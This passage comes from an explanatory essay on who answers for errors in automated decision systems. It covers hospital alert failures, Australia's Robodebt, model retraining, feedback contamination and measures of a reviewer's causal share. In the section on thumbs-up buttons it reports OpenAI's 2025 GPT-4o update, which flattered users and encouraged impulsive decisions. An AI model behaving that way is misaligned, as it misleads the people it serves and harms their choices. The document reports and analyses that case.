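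Changing a rule in a system like XCON can cause errors in orders that it previously handled correctly. Programmers call this a regression, and researchers who study learned models have adopted the term. An office that retrains its model has a similar problem, although an engineer working on XCON can at least trace which rules produced a bad order.

Hospital alerts are a harder test for the idea that people can find a rule's faults by reading it, because many are short and simple. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another computer system. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes this failure and three others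 at the hospital. In one of the others, an accidental edit disabled an alert about lead screening for children, and in another, a software upgrade set off many spurious alerts.

The thyroid alert was faulty from 2009 to February 2013, according to ThinkReliability, a consultancy that analysed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected* reports that the researchers came across the first fault by chance during a demonstration, and found the other three only when they went through the records of all 201 alerts. A missing alert is especially hard to notice, because a doctor who sees no reminder has no reason to think there should have been one. The problem extends beyond Boston. Miliard's *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* reports a survey of chief medical information officers in which 93 per cent had experienced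 at least one such malfunction, and two thirds had them every year.

Reading the thyroid rule alone would not have revealed the fault, because its wording was the same and the code had changed elsewhere. Something similar happened at the Mayo Clinic, which has about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff while they work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines one that warns when a patient's isolation precautions don't match the patient's infection. In April 2023 staff suddenly began overriding it far more often. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The cause was a change in clinic policy, which no longer required everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. A panel of more than thirty specialists met regularly to discuss the clinic's alerts, but they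 did not recognise this one.

These cases count heavily against the premise that people can find a rule's faults by reading or testing it, but much less against the premise about correcting cases together. Once the hospital in Boston knew about the amiodarone code, it could repair the alert for everyone and in principle search for patients who took the drug and had missed their tests. Hospitals can also learn from faults found elsewhere. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns of failure in different organisations and different record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine faults and traced many of them to one kind of mistake. Lists meant to contain only ways of giving a drug that affect the whole body also included others, such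 as creams or drops. A hospital that hears about this can check its own lists in an afternoon.

Correcting cases as a group still depends on what data the owner has stored. In the invented office, a query finds the 180 claims because the database contains each claimant's pay. The cleaner with four-weekly wages is harder to find. If the office kept only the pay for the month of the claim, the cleaner's €1,600 looks the same as a regular monthly wage of €1,600. The office would have to write to everyone it had refused and ask for more payslips.

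### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 even though its rule was easy to understand, officials could foresee the error and the government could identify the victims.

The scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. By law, payments depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the average could be badly wrong. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job and then correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation spread the wages over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have been working while on benefits. The Australian government made the opposite error to the benefits office in the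 cleaner's case, which looked at one month when the law required a yearly average.

From 2016 the process was largely automated, and the averaged figure often stood unless the person produced old payslips to disprove it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts calculated this way would be unlawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal and kept using averaging. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case.

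After that, the government corrected the cases together, much as one would expect from the argument. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaged income. It could have done so years earlier, because the method of calculation was always known. An owner's ability to correct errors doesn't help anyone while the owner refuses to admit them. But it does make responsibility easier to assign, since the Australian government could hardly say that its errors were scattered or unpredictable.

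### Correcting a learned system's errors together

Only some of the 400 errors in the invented office fit the argument that such errors have no identifiable common cause. Those affecting people paid every four weeks occurred because an engineer recorded pay by calendar month. If a caseworker notices three such refusals and the office has stored pay intervals, it can find every claimant paid every four weeks and calculate their average income correctly before the model scores them. The repair takes one query and one change, even though the cause lies in the data rather than in a written rule.

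A pattern in a model's errors is hard to find unless someone happens to notice it. Researchers have developed programs that sort a model's mistakes into groups of similar cases and suggest what the cases in each group have in common. One such program, Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022), found only 36 per cent of 1,235 groups on which the researchers already knew that a model performed badly, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found.

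Even a correct description of a group of errors may not help an owner find them. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify 4,933 of the negative flips in their study, and checked a sample of fifty by hand. In 31.3 per cent of the classified flips, the newer model gave too much weight to a single keyword, condition or side topic. When the researchers gave the models a more elaborate marking scheme, the most common fault was excessive strictness, and in 18.3 per cent of the flips the model's reasoning was sound but its grade contradicted it. A developer could use these findings to improve the instructions, but an office can't search its database for claims in which the model gave too much weight to one detail.

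An owner can also avoid flips by not retraining. A frozen model gives the same recommendation for the same claim next year, so staff can learn its weaknesses. But it also keeps its old errors and slowly goes out of date as wages, jobs and laws change.

The owner can also change the threshold, and can list every affected claim beforehand. Suppose 500 claims score between 0.7 and 0.8, and refusal is correct for 380 of them. If the office raises the threshold to 0.8, it prevents 120 wrongful refusals and makes 380 wrongful payments. It might reasonably decide to send all 500 to a caseworker instead, with the payslips attached.

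If the owner retrains the model, the developer can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalised their new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with an extra penalty on examples the old model had got right. This cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of images and barely changed the overall error rate. Averaging the outputs of many models lowered negative flips to 1.70 per cent, but required about sixteen times as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts inside a model.

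*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the old model running and chooses between the two models' answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tried a simple version that sent the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three trials they report produced a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Going back to the old model fixes some errors that the new model introduced, but also brings back errors that the new model had corrected.

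Developers can also edit a model directly. In 2022 Meng and colleagues showed that they could change a single fact in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by altering a small part of it. But when Gupta and colleagues made a long series of edits in 2024, the model gradually lost the earlier ones and became worse at unrelated tasks, and then its performance collapsed. Editing would probably not help the benefits office much anyway, because a model that scores claims is unlikely to store "four-weekly pay" as a single fact that somebody can correct.

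The easiest remedy is to compare the two versions. The invented office has only two possible recommendations, so a claim can go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, only if the versions disagree about it. The office can run both on last year's 10,000 claims and list the 210 disagreements, which are the 150 repaired claims and the 60 spoiled ones. A caseworker who decides forty claims a day could review the list in just over five days and would come across every negative flip. The office could also run both versions on each new claim and flag the disagreements. Neither comparison would reveal the 250 claims that both versions get wrong. But the owner can find the errors an update creates as a group, whereas a caseworker who sees only the new version's recommendation cannot tell that the old one was different.

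### Limits on where the system operates

A system's owner can limit which cases it handles, so scattered errors don't by themselves make reviewers responsible for catching them. Factories often put a robot in an area that people may not enter, so that it never encounters a situation it can't handle. Engineers call this area the robot's work envelope, and "envelopment" now also means restricting the data, tasks and outputs of software whose workings nobody can fully explain.

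*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines how the Danish Business Authority handles errors in its learned models. The agency runs Denmark's company register and uses the models for jobs such as checking documents and looking for signs of fraud. One model checks whether a document carries a signature. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the toy as a signed document. The agency then added a filter that removes any image that isn't a document before it reaches the model. The filter corrected a whole class of errors at once, and nobody had to know why the model had misclassified the toy.

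The agency also keeps its models fixed, rather than letting them learn continuously from new cases, until data scientists and caseworkers decide together that they need retraining. Caseworkers can adjust the thresholds of some models, and they can "mute" a model whose output is useless. Developers then take the muted model down and retrain it. Around 160 written rules check companies' financial reports, and some prevent a company from filing until it has corrected an error. A caseworker also verifies every model suggestion that affects the agency's customers.

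The Danish agency therefore still relies on reviewers, but it has made their job feasible. A caseworker can check the signature model's output in seconds by looking at the page. In the invented office, a caseworker needs fifteen minutes to find and read a claimant's payslips but has only twelve minutes for the whole claim. In both offices, the owner chose the model's tasks and so determined how hard its mistakes would be to spot.

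It is hard to say how well the Danish limits work, because Asatiani and colleagues relied mostly on interviews with people who build or use the models. They did not measure how many errors the limits prevented or follow the effects over the long term. Limits work best against inputs that are obviously strange. The cleaner's claim looks ordinary, so no filter would stop it unless somebody had already thought of four-weekly pay. Limits also take up caseworkers' time. If 600 of the office's claimants are paid every four weeks and the office excludes their claims from the model, caseworkers will spend 150 hours a year reading those payslips.

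Asatiani and colleagues add that an organisation should look hard for a model that people can understand before it tries to contain one that they can't. For many problems, several models are about equally accurate, and there is a good chance that people can understand one of them. A benefits office with a few dozen facts about each claimant may well be in this position. If it chose a model that people can't understand without looking for one that they can, it is partly to blame when nobody can see where the errors come from.

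### Errors as "bugs"

Describing the errors of learned systems as scattered and unavoidable is risky, because the description is convenient for the people who build and run them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that programmers were avoiding accountability by treating bugs as a natural hazard of software. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that learned systems have made this excuse more believable. Every statistical model makes some mistakes, and one that appears to make none has probably memorised its training data. Any particular mistake is therefore easy to present as nobody's fault.

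Cooper and colleagues give the example of a tumour-detection system that its developers expect to be 94 per cent accurate. If it reaches 94 per cent, the developers can say that the missed tumours were part of the expected 6 per cent. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, even when the cause was carelessness or a change in the patients that they should have noticed. Either way, nobody answers for the missed tumours. Cooper and colleagues reply that people chose the margin of error when they selected the data and the type of model and decided that 94 per cent was good enough.

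The same reply applies to the benefits office. Its first model was 96 per cent accurate, and its owner could truthfully have told the cleaner that some errors were inevitable. But the engineer did not have to record pay by calendar month, and a department head did not have to ignore two complaints about the result. An owner who can forecast that about 400 claims will go wrong is still responsible for asking which ones, and the caseworker cannot use the forecast to find them.

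Views about which errors are inevitable can also change. Cooper and colleagues give the example of discrimination by learned systems. Many computer scientists developed methods to reduce it, and came to expect the same of others, rather than treating it as a bug or as an unavoidable result of training on records of an unfair society. Views about negative flips may be changing in the same way. Yan and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers could prevent almost two thirds of them in one experiment, and running the old and new versions side by side is even simpler. An owner who replaces a model in 2026 without making that comparison has little excuse for calling the new errors unforeseeable, and even less for expecting a caseworker with twelve minutes per claim to find them.

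## How reviewers' approvals and corrections can teach the system its own errors

When the invented office retrained its model, the developer used corrected files, which take work to produce because somebody has to go back to the payslips and decide each claim again. Training on the caseworkers' approvals and overrides from that year takes less work, since those decisions have already been made. But in some of them, a caseworker approved the model's mistake. Feedback contamination occurs when wrong approvals or wrong corrections enter the data a developer uses to retrain a system.

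One careless click can therefore affect claimants the caseworker will never meet, which can't happen with a rule-based system. Machine learning thus increases the reviewer's causal contribution to errors, but not necessarily the reviewer's blame.

In the cleaner's claim, contamination works like this:

1. The model scores the claim above 0.7, and the screen shows "refuse".
2. The caseworker approves the refusal after ten seconds.
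3. The office stores the claim with the outcome "refused". The record doesn't show whether anybody opened the payslips.
4. At the end of the year, the developer treats every stored outcome as the right answer and retrains the model.
5. The new model gives a high score to the next person with two paydays in a month, and another caseworker sees "refuse".

An appeal could break the chain at the third step, but only if the cleaner files one and wins, and the office then changes the stored outcome.

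Training on users' decisions is a standard technique. In *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, Andersen and Maalej (2023) compiled ten reusable designs for software developers. "Thumbs Up or Down" lets people confirm or correct a prediction while they work, and "Continuous Learning" regularly retrains the model on examples that arise during use. Andersen and Maalej warn that both people and models make mistakes. But the only drawback they list for "Thumbs Up or Down" is that correcting predictions may distract users from their work, and they list none for "Continuous Learning".

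### Where the wrong labels come from

A label is the answer attached to a training example, here "pay" or "refuse". Wrong labels probably come most often from passive approval, where the caseworker accepts the recommendation because of automation bias or because they have twenty more claims to decide that day.

Mistaken overrides can teach the model to get cases wrong that it had been getting right. Suppose the model correctly recommends payment, but the caseworker mistakes a student loan for wages and refuses. A developer may treat that refusal as an especially valuable training label, because it seems to show an expert correcting the model.

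Reviewers make some corrections only to save work. If a refusal requires a two-page letter and a payment doesn't, a tired caseworker may change a few borderline refusals to payments. The stored answers then partly reflect which option was less work.

Reviewers can also manipulate the system deliberately. A caseworker who believes that self-employed people cheat could override every recommendation to pay them, hoping that the next model will learn to recommend refusal. If anyone can submit feedback, outsiders can try the same thing.

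Labels can also mislead when an outcome is missing. A later check may reveal that the office wrongly paid a claim, but if nobody appeals a wrongful refusal, there is no similar evidence of the mistake. Lenders have the same problem because they can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. In medicine, even a correct warning can look like a false alarm, because the doctor acts on it, the patient recovers, and the record looks like that of a patient who was never in danger.

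### Three accuracy figures for one model

Another hypothetical system, less accurate than the benefits office's, makes 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. The reviewers catch 4 of the errors, approve the other 6, and never override a correct recommendation.

The model gets 90 of the 100 recommendations right. Reviewers correct four of its ten errors and approve the other six, so 94 of the final decisions are right and six wrong labels go into the training data. Because the reviewers agreed with the model 96 times, an owner who measures accuracy by counting overrides will report 96 per cent, when the model's true accuracy is 90 per cent.

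The agreement figure is not just too high. It gets higher as the reviewers get worse:

| Errors caught, out of 10 | Final decisions right | Agreement with the model | Wrong labels stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 94% | 96% | 6 |
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 10 |

An owner whose reviewers approve everything will therefore see a perfect model. The owner might reasonably conclude that it needs fewer reviewers.

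Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a theoretical paper on delegating work to AI systems, separates success before correction from success after it. If a system is right with probability *s* and a corrector catches a fraction *c* of its errors, the success rate after correction is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

If a system is right 90 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 40 per cent of its errors, it appears to be right 94 per cent of the time (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.4). Good correction hides how weak the system is, a problem Azevedo calls "masking". In Azevedo's example, a system that is right 67 per cent of the time appears to be right 90 per cent of the time because the corrector catches 70 per cent of its errors. Azevedo argues that an organisation should decide how much authority to give a system based only on how often it is right before correction.

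That seems right, but the owner in the example has no record of the 90 per cent figure. The database contains the recommendations and the final decisions, and comparing them gives 96 per cent. Somebody has to work out the right answers independently to find the 90 per cent.

The effect of the six wrong labels depends on whether they have something in common. If they are scattered, correct labels on similar cases may outweigh them. Suppose instead that all ten errors concern people paid every four weeks, and that the original training data contained ten similar claims, all wrongly refused. Suppose also that the model's score is the share of similar claims that ended in refusal, and that the owner uses the benefits office's threshold of 0.7.

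The retraining data now contain 20 such claims, 16 of them marked "refuse". The score is therefore 0.8, and the model makes the same mistake again. If another ten of these claims arrive before each retraining and the reviewers keep catching four, the score falls to 0.73 and then to 0.70, at which point the recommendation changes. By then the reviewers have approved 18 wrongful refusals. If they catch only two in ten, the score never falls below 0.8, so retraining never removes the error.

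Real models combine many facts about each case, so they won't follow this arithmetic exactly. But it shows that some correct overrides may not be enough to teach a model anything, even when each one spares a claimant a wrong decision.

### Error amplification in medicine

Researchers have studied this process most closely in medicine, mainly by simulation. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) starts from an example of Challen's in which a model wrongly predicts that a very ill patient will die. The doctors believe the prediction and give painkillers instead of treatment. The patient dies, and the record then shows the prediction as correct.

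Adam and colleagues trained a model to predict death using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where roughly a tenth of the patients died. Whenever the model predicted death for a survivor and a simulated doctor followed the prediction, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death before retraining. In one experiment, the first model wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of survivors. When the simulated doctors always followed the model, that share rose with every update.

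Retraining barely changed the model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The retrained model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but it scored more of the survivors above the high-risk cutoff, a problem that a developer who watched only the AUC would have missed.

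The researchers also tested a model that learned from records up to 1997 and was never updated. It did much worse than a model they updated with clean data, but better than one they updated with contaminated data. An owner that doesn't know whether its data is contaminated therefore can't tell whether retraining will help.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) defines error amplification as a cycle in which a model's errors corrupt later labels and retraining reinforces them, until the model predicts its own outputs instead of what it is supposed to predict. False alarms grew more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

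One study compared two ways of reducing wrong labels to the same number. One model had a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, but only a random half of the false alarms were recorded as deaths, as if people had corrected the rest. The other had a stricter threshold and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, with no corrections. The first model deteriorated considerably less, probably because a stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some high-confidence ones. Reviewers can therefore help a lot even if they miss half of the errors.

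Reviewers don't choose the model's threshold or its complexity, but both affected how well it performed over time. The threshold that scored best on the first day, by a common measure that balances missed deaths against false alarms, had a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent. A threshold with a 9 per cent rate scored slightly worse at first but generally led to a better model after a few years of updates. Simpler models also held up better than complex ones, which can fit incorrect labels more closely.

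Most of these experiments assume the worst case, in which every false alarm turns into a recorded death. That amounts to having no human review, and real intensive-care doctors don't stop treating every patient a model predicts will die. The simulations show how contamination could ruin a model, but give little idea of how fast it happens in a working hospital.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews, and staff disagreed with 34 of them. The researchers then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. In the condition closest to what they had observed, about 10 per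 cent of alerts led staff to prevent the deterioration.

Contamination changed the AUC by less than 2 per cent at any single retraining, though the losses added up over time. But CHARTwatch's contamination comes from missing outcomes rather than approved mistakes. When staff prevent an event that the model correctly predicted, the record makes the warning look false. The 2022 paper does not count this as error amplification. The Toronto result is therefore reassuring about one source of contamination at one hospital, but it provides little evidence about the cleaner.

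Contamination can also spread to other models. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research in which using one model to change patients' care often made later models less accurate, including models built for other purposes. One owner may therefore contaminate data that another will train on.

### Thumbs-up buttons and accepted code

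Consumer software collects much more feedback than a benefits office. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers train a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, and for the update that proved sycophantic, OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, nobody can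 say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The tests before release did not catch the model's flattery. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it could not show that the ratings were misleading. The benefits office's test had the same flaw, because it compared the model's output with the decisions of past caseworkers.

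Most of these users accurately reported that they liked an answer when they pressed thumbs-up. The error came from treating their liking an answer as evidence that it was good. A caseworker's approval can be misread in the same way, since it may mean only that the caseworker saw no reason to object in the time available.

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has a model called Tab that suggests the next piece of code. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. According to Plushcap, Cursor trained the model on programmers' responses, rewarding it for accepted suggestions and penalising it for rejected ones, so that it would make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance was at least 25 per cent.

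Rewarding accepted suggestions and penalizing rejected ones sets a minimum chance of acceptance, below which showing nothing scores better on average. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores 3 points, a rejected one loses 1, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion scores 3*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.25.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions and has a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to dismiss fewer bad ones. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better, because a programmer who accepts code with a subtle bug rewards the model for the bug.

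Rejections are also ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of the same kind, which records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still considering a good suggestion.

ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new model and collecting data on it takes one and a half to two hours. This speed lets the developer learn how people respond to the current model instead of an old one. A bad suggestion usually wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time, or a few hours if it hides a bug. But a benefits office that copied this design would be training on refusals long before the first appeal arrived.

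### Does giving feedback change how people see a system?

Reviewers who correct a system every day may come to trust it less, and would then probably check more and produce cleaner labels. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 people recruited online. Participants viewed 90 photographs in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes and included errors in 18 of the images. Some participants redrew the boxes, believing that the system would learn from this, while others only marked each image as right or wrong.

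The participants who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even in groups where its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember a mistake better after having to fix it.

Their follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), makes this finding look less secure. The first of its three experiments reused some of the original data, added new participants and kept the system's accuracy at 80 per cent. The people who redrew boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. But neither their trust nor their estimates of its accuracy differed significantly from those of people who only marked images, although both fell according to the abstract. Telling people that the system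 was learning from them made no significant difference either.

The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used software that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants also chose the words they thought should determine how a passage was sorted, a partly subjective choice. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. But participants in general, including those who gave no feedback, came to think the system was getting more accurate when it wasn't.

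This last result may be the most worrying for a benefits office, because reviewers who wrongly believe a model is improving have a reason to check it less. But these sessions lasted between 11 and 24 minutes on average, and nobody lost money because of a wrong answer, so they can't show what happens to a caseworker after two years.

### Who answers for contaminated data

A caseworker may share the blame for the cleaner's refusal, but is much harder to hold responsible for the refusals that next year's model will recommend. The caseworker may not know about the retraining, and can't see the other labels, test the new model or stop its release. The owner can do all three, and also decided to treat a twelve-minute decision about one person as a correct answer for everyone like them.

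The developer trained the first model on 50,000 claims that people had decided without seeing a recommendation. The owner can fairly defend this, because the labels have to come from somewhere and trained caseworkers are the obvious source, just as doctors' diagnoses are for a hospital's model. The defence is weaker for the second model because, as Adam and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper, once a model is in use the labels mix human error with machine error and nobody can separate them afterwards. An owner who knows this and still trains on every approval is taking a risk with other people's claims.

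Reviewers are sometimes partly responsible. The caseworker who tries to turn the model against self-employed people is to blame for the result, although the owner should still have to explain why nobody noticed hundreds of similar overrides. A reviewer is also more responsible if the owner has explained that corrections will train the next model and has provided enough time to make them properly, though few jobs with forty claims a day will meet both conditions.

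OpenAI took this view of its own case, writing that user feedback was critical to its decisions but that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." Responsibility was easy to assign there because OpenAI is both owner and developer, and nobody would expect millions of ChatGPT users to answer for a training method. If an outside developer pools feedback from many offices, one office's bad approvals can make another's recommendations worse. The second office then has a complaint against the developer, and it would be odd to send that complaint to the first office's caseworkers.

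Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) raise a related question in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, which concerns medical systems that keep learning while doctors use them. If using such a system counts as research, hospitals would normally need ethical review and patients' consent, both of which are the institution's responsibility. The EU's rule on feedback loops likewise concerns how developers build a system rather than how carefully reviewers check its recommendations.

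### Keeping errors out of the training data

The most useful remedy is an independent audit sample. The office picks claims at random, and someone decides each one from the full file without seeing the model's recommendation. Comparing these decisions with the recommendations gives the success rate before correction, which Azevedo wants but can't get from the database.

The sample does not need to be large. If an audit of 200 claims finds that the model got 90 per cent right, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which is enough to rule out the 96 per cent suggested by reviewers' agreement with the model. At fifteen minutes per file, reading 200 claims takes 50 hours. The auditors have to apply the law rather than the office's habits, or they will look at the cleaner's €1,600 month and confirm the refusal.

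Adam and colleagues suggest a version for hospitals in the 2022 paper. For a random sample of patients, doctors would record their opinion before they see the prediction and again immediately afterwards. The difference shows how much the model sways them, and developers can leave out cases where its predictions seem unreliable. Asking only afterwards isn't enough, because the prediction may already have influenced the answer.

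*Augmenting the algorithm* (Grønsund and Aanestad, 2020) reports a two-year study of a firm in international maritime trade that made auditing part of its regular work as it introduced an algorithm for analysis and prediction. Some human work shifted to auditing, which meant establishing the right answers and comparing the algorithm's output with them. People also altered the algorithm and the way the firm collected its data. This required new roles and a different division of expertise, so checking the algorithm became a separate job from using it. A benefits office would have to create and fund similar jobs.

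Delaying updates can also help if errors are corrected in the meantime. For example, an office could wait until the deadline for appeals has passed and train on the corrected outcomes. Simply retraining less often does little. In the 2022 simulations, the frequency of updates made a significant difference only when developers discarded old data as they went, because contaminated labels then made up a growing share of the remaining data.

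Owners can also give labels different weights. An approval that followed a careful reading of the payslips might count fully and a ten-second approval not at all. The simplest version leaves out every case in which the model recommended the outcome that can confirm itself, which for the office is refusal. This crude method worked best in both sets of simulations by Adam and colleagues, and in the 2020 set the labels it removed were almost exactly the incorrect ones. But it also throws away many correct labels, and it wouldn't help the cleaner much, because the mistake about four-weekly pay was already in the original 50,000 claims.

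In the 2022 tests on credit-risk data, none of the three software methods for detecting wrong labels did better than chance at finding labels corrupted by the model. Such labels are hard to spot because they agree with the model and tend to look like its other predictions.

Missing outcomes need a different treatment. Some engineers recommend making a few decisions at random, to see what happens in cases the model would have turned down. Adam and colleagues thought in 2020 that doctors would never accept this, because two similar patients might get different predictions. A gentler option for the benefits office is to choose some refused claims at random, request all the payslips and pay anyone it should have paid.

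If an owner can't do any of this, it can still leave caseworkers' approvals out of the training data. The model will gradually go out of date, but at least it won't be trained on its own mistakes.

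## How much a reviewer changes the outcome

A caseworker who approves every recommendation doesn't change any decisions. Most reviewers override at least a few recommendations, so they change some outcomes. Researchers can measure how much reviewers change outcomes, and whether the changes are improvements, without first deciding who deserves blame.

### A formula for the reviewer's share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a model that gives a person a share of causal responsibility for the decisions they make with a system's help. The share depends on how well the system's output alone predicts the person's decisions. It ranges from 0, when the output always determines the decision, to 1, when the output doesn't help predict it at all.

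The model measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for two outcomes. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time comes in between, at 0.29 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will seldom be wrong. In general, if each outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

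H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Let X be the person's decision and Y the system's recommendation. The person's share is then

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone sees the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

In a simplified office, the system recommends payment for half the claims and refusal for the other half, and the reviewer follows 95 per cent of the recommendations of each kind. Half the final decisions are refusals, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the decision is as predictable as the coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time:

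H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29.

The reviewer's share is therefore about 0.29. It falls to about 0.08 for a reviewer who follows 99 per cent of recommendations and rises to 0.72 for one who follows 80 per cent.

These shares are much larger than the proportion of recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Rare overrides have a large effect in the formula because nobody can predict from the recommendations alone which ones the reviewer will override.

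### Testing the model in an imaginary factory

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students, who played quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it represented an intact item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be taller, but the two groups overlapped in height. A small square showed how a classification system had labelled the item, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

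The researchers controlled how well the students and the system could tell intact items from defective ones. They measured this ability, called sensitivity, as the distance between the average intact item and the average defective one, in standard deviations. A system with a sensitivity of 1 got 69 per cent of items right, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 got 87 per cent. The researchers gave the students the same two levels by changing how much the rectangles overlapped.

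| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions assume a perfectly rational person who gives the coloured square the weight it deserves. Most of the predictions were fairly close, but students with poor judgement took a far larger share than they should have when working with the good system. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, equivalent to about 84 per cent correct. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the square. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability.

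A second experiment gave 30 students with poor judgement two good systems that differed only in their thresholds. One threshold suited the points scheme, and the other let almost no defective items through but flagged 65 per cent of intact ones. The reviewer's predicted share was 12 per cent with the first system and 73 per cent with the second, and the measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent. An owner who moves a threshold can therefore double the reviewer's share without making the reviewer or the system any better or worse at the task.

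In both experiments the students judged their own share fairly accurately, though outside observers may not. But the students learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas a caseworker may wait months for an appeal and never hears about most mistakes.

### What the share leaves out

A reviewer can have a large share without making good decisions. One who tossed a coin for every claim would score 1, the maximum. In the simplified office, a reviewer who overrode 5 per cent of the recommendations at random would score 0.29, the same as one who overrode only wrong ones. A reviewer who did the opposite of every recommendation would change every outcome but score 0, because anyone could predict the decisions from the recommendations.

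The share is also an average over many decisions, and the formula is valid only if the reviewer behaves much the same way throughout. If a caseworker gets tired in the afternoon, a single figure for the day will be misleading.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for a single past decision. The first concerns information and measures how far the reviewer's own observations moved the conclusion away from what the system's information alone would suggest. A caseworker who never opened the cleaner's payslips added no information and scores 0.

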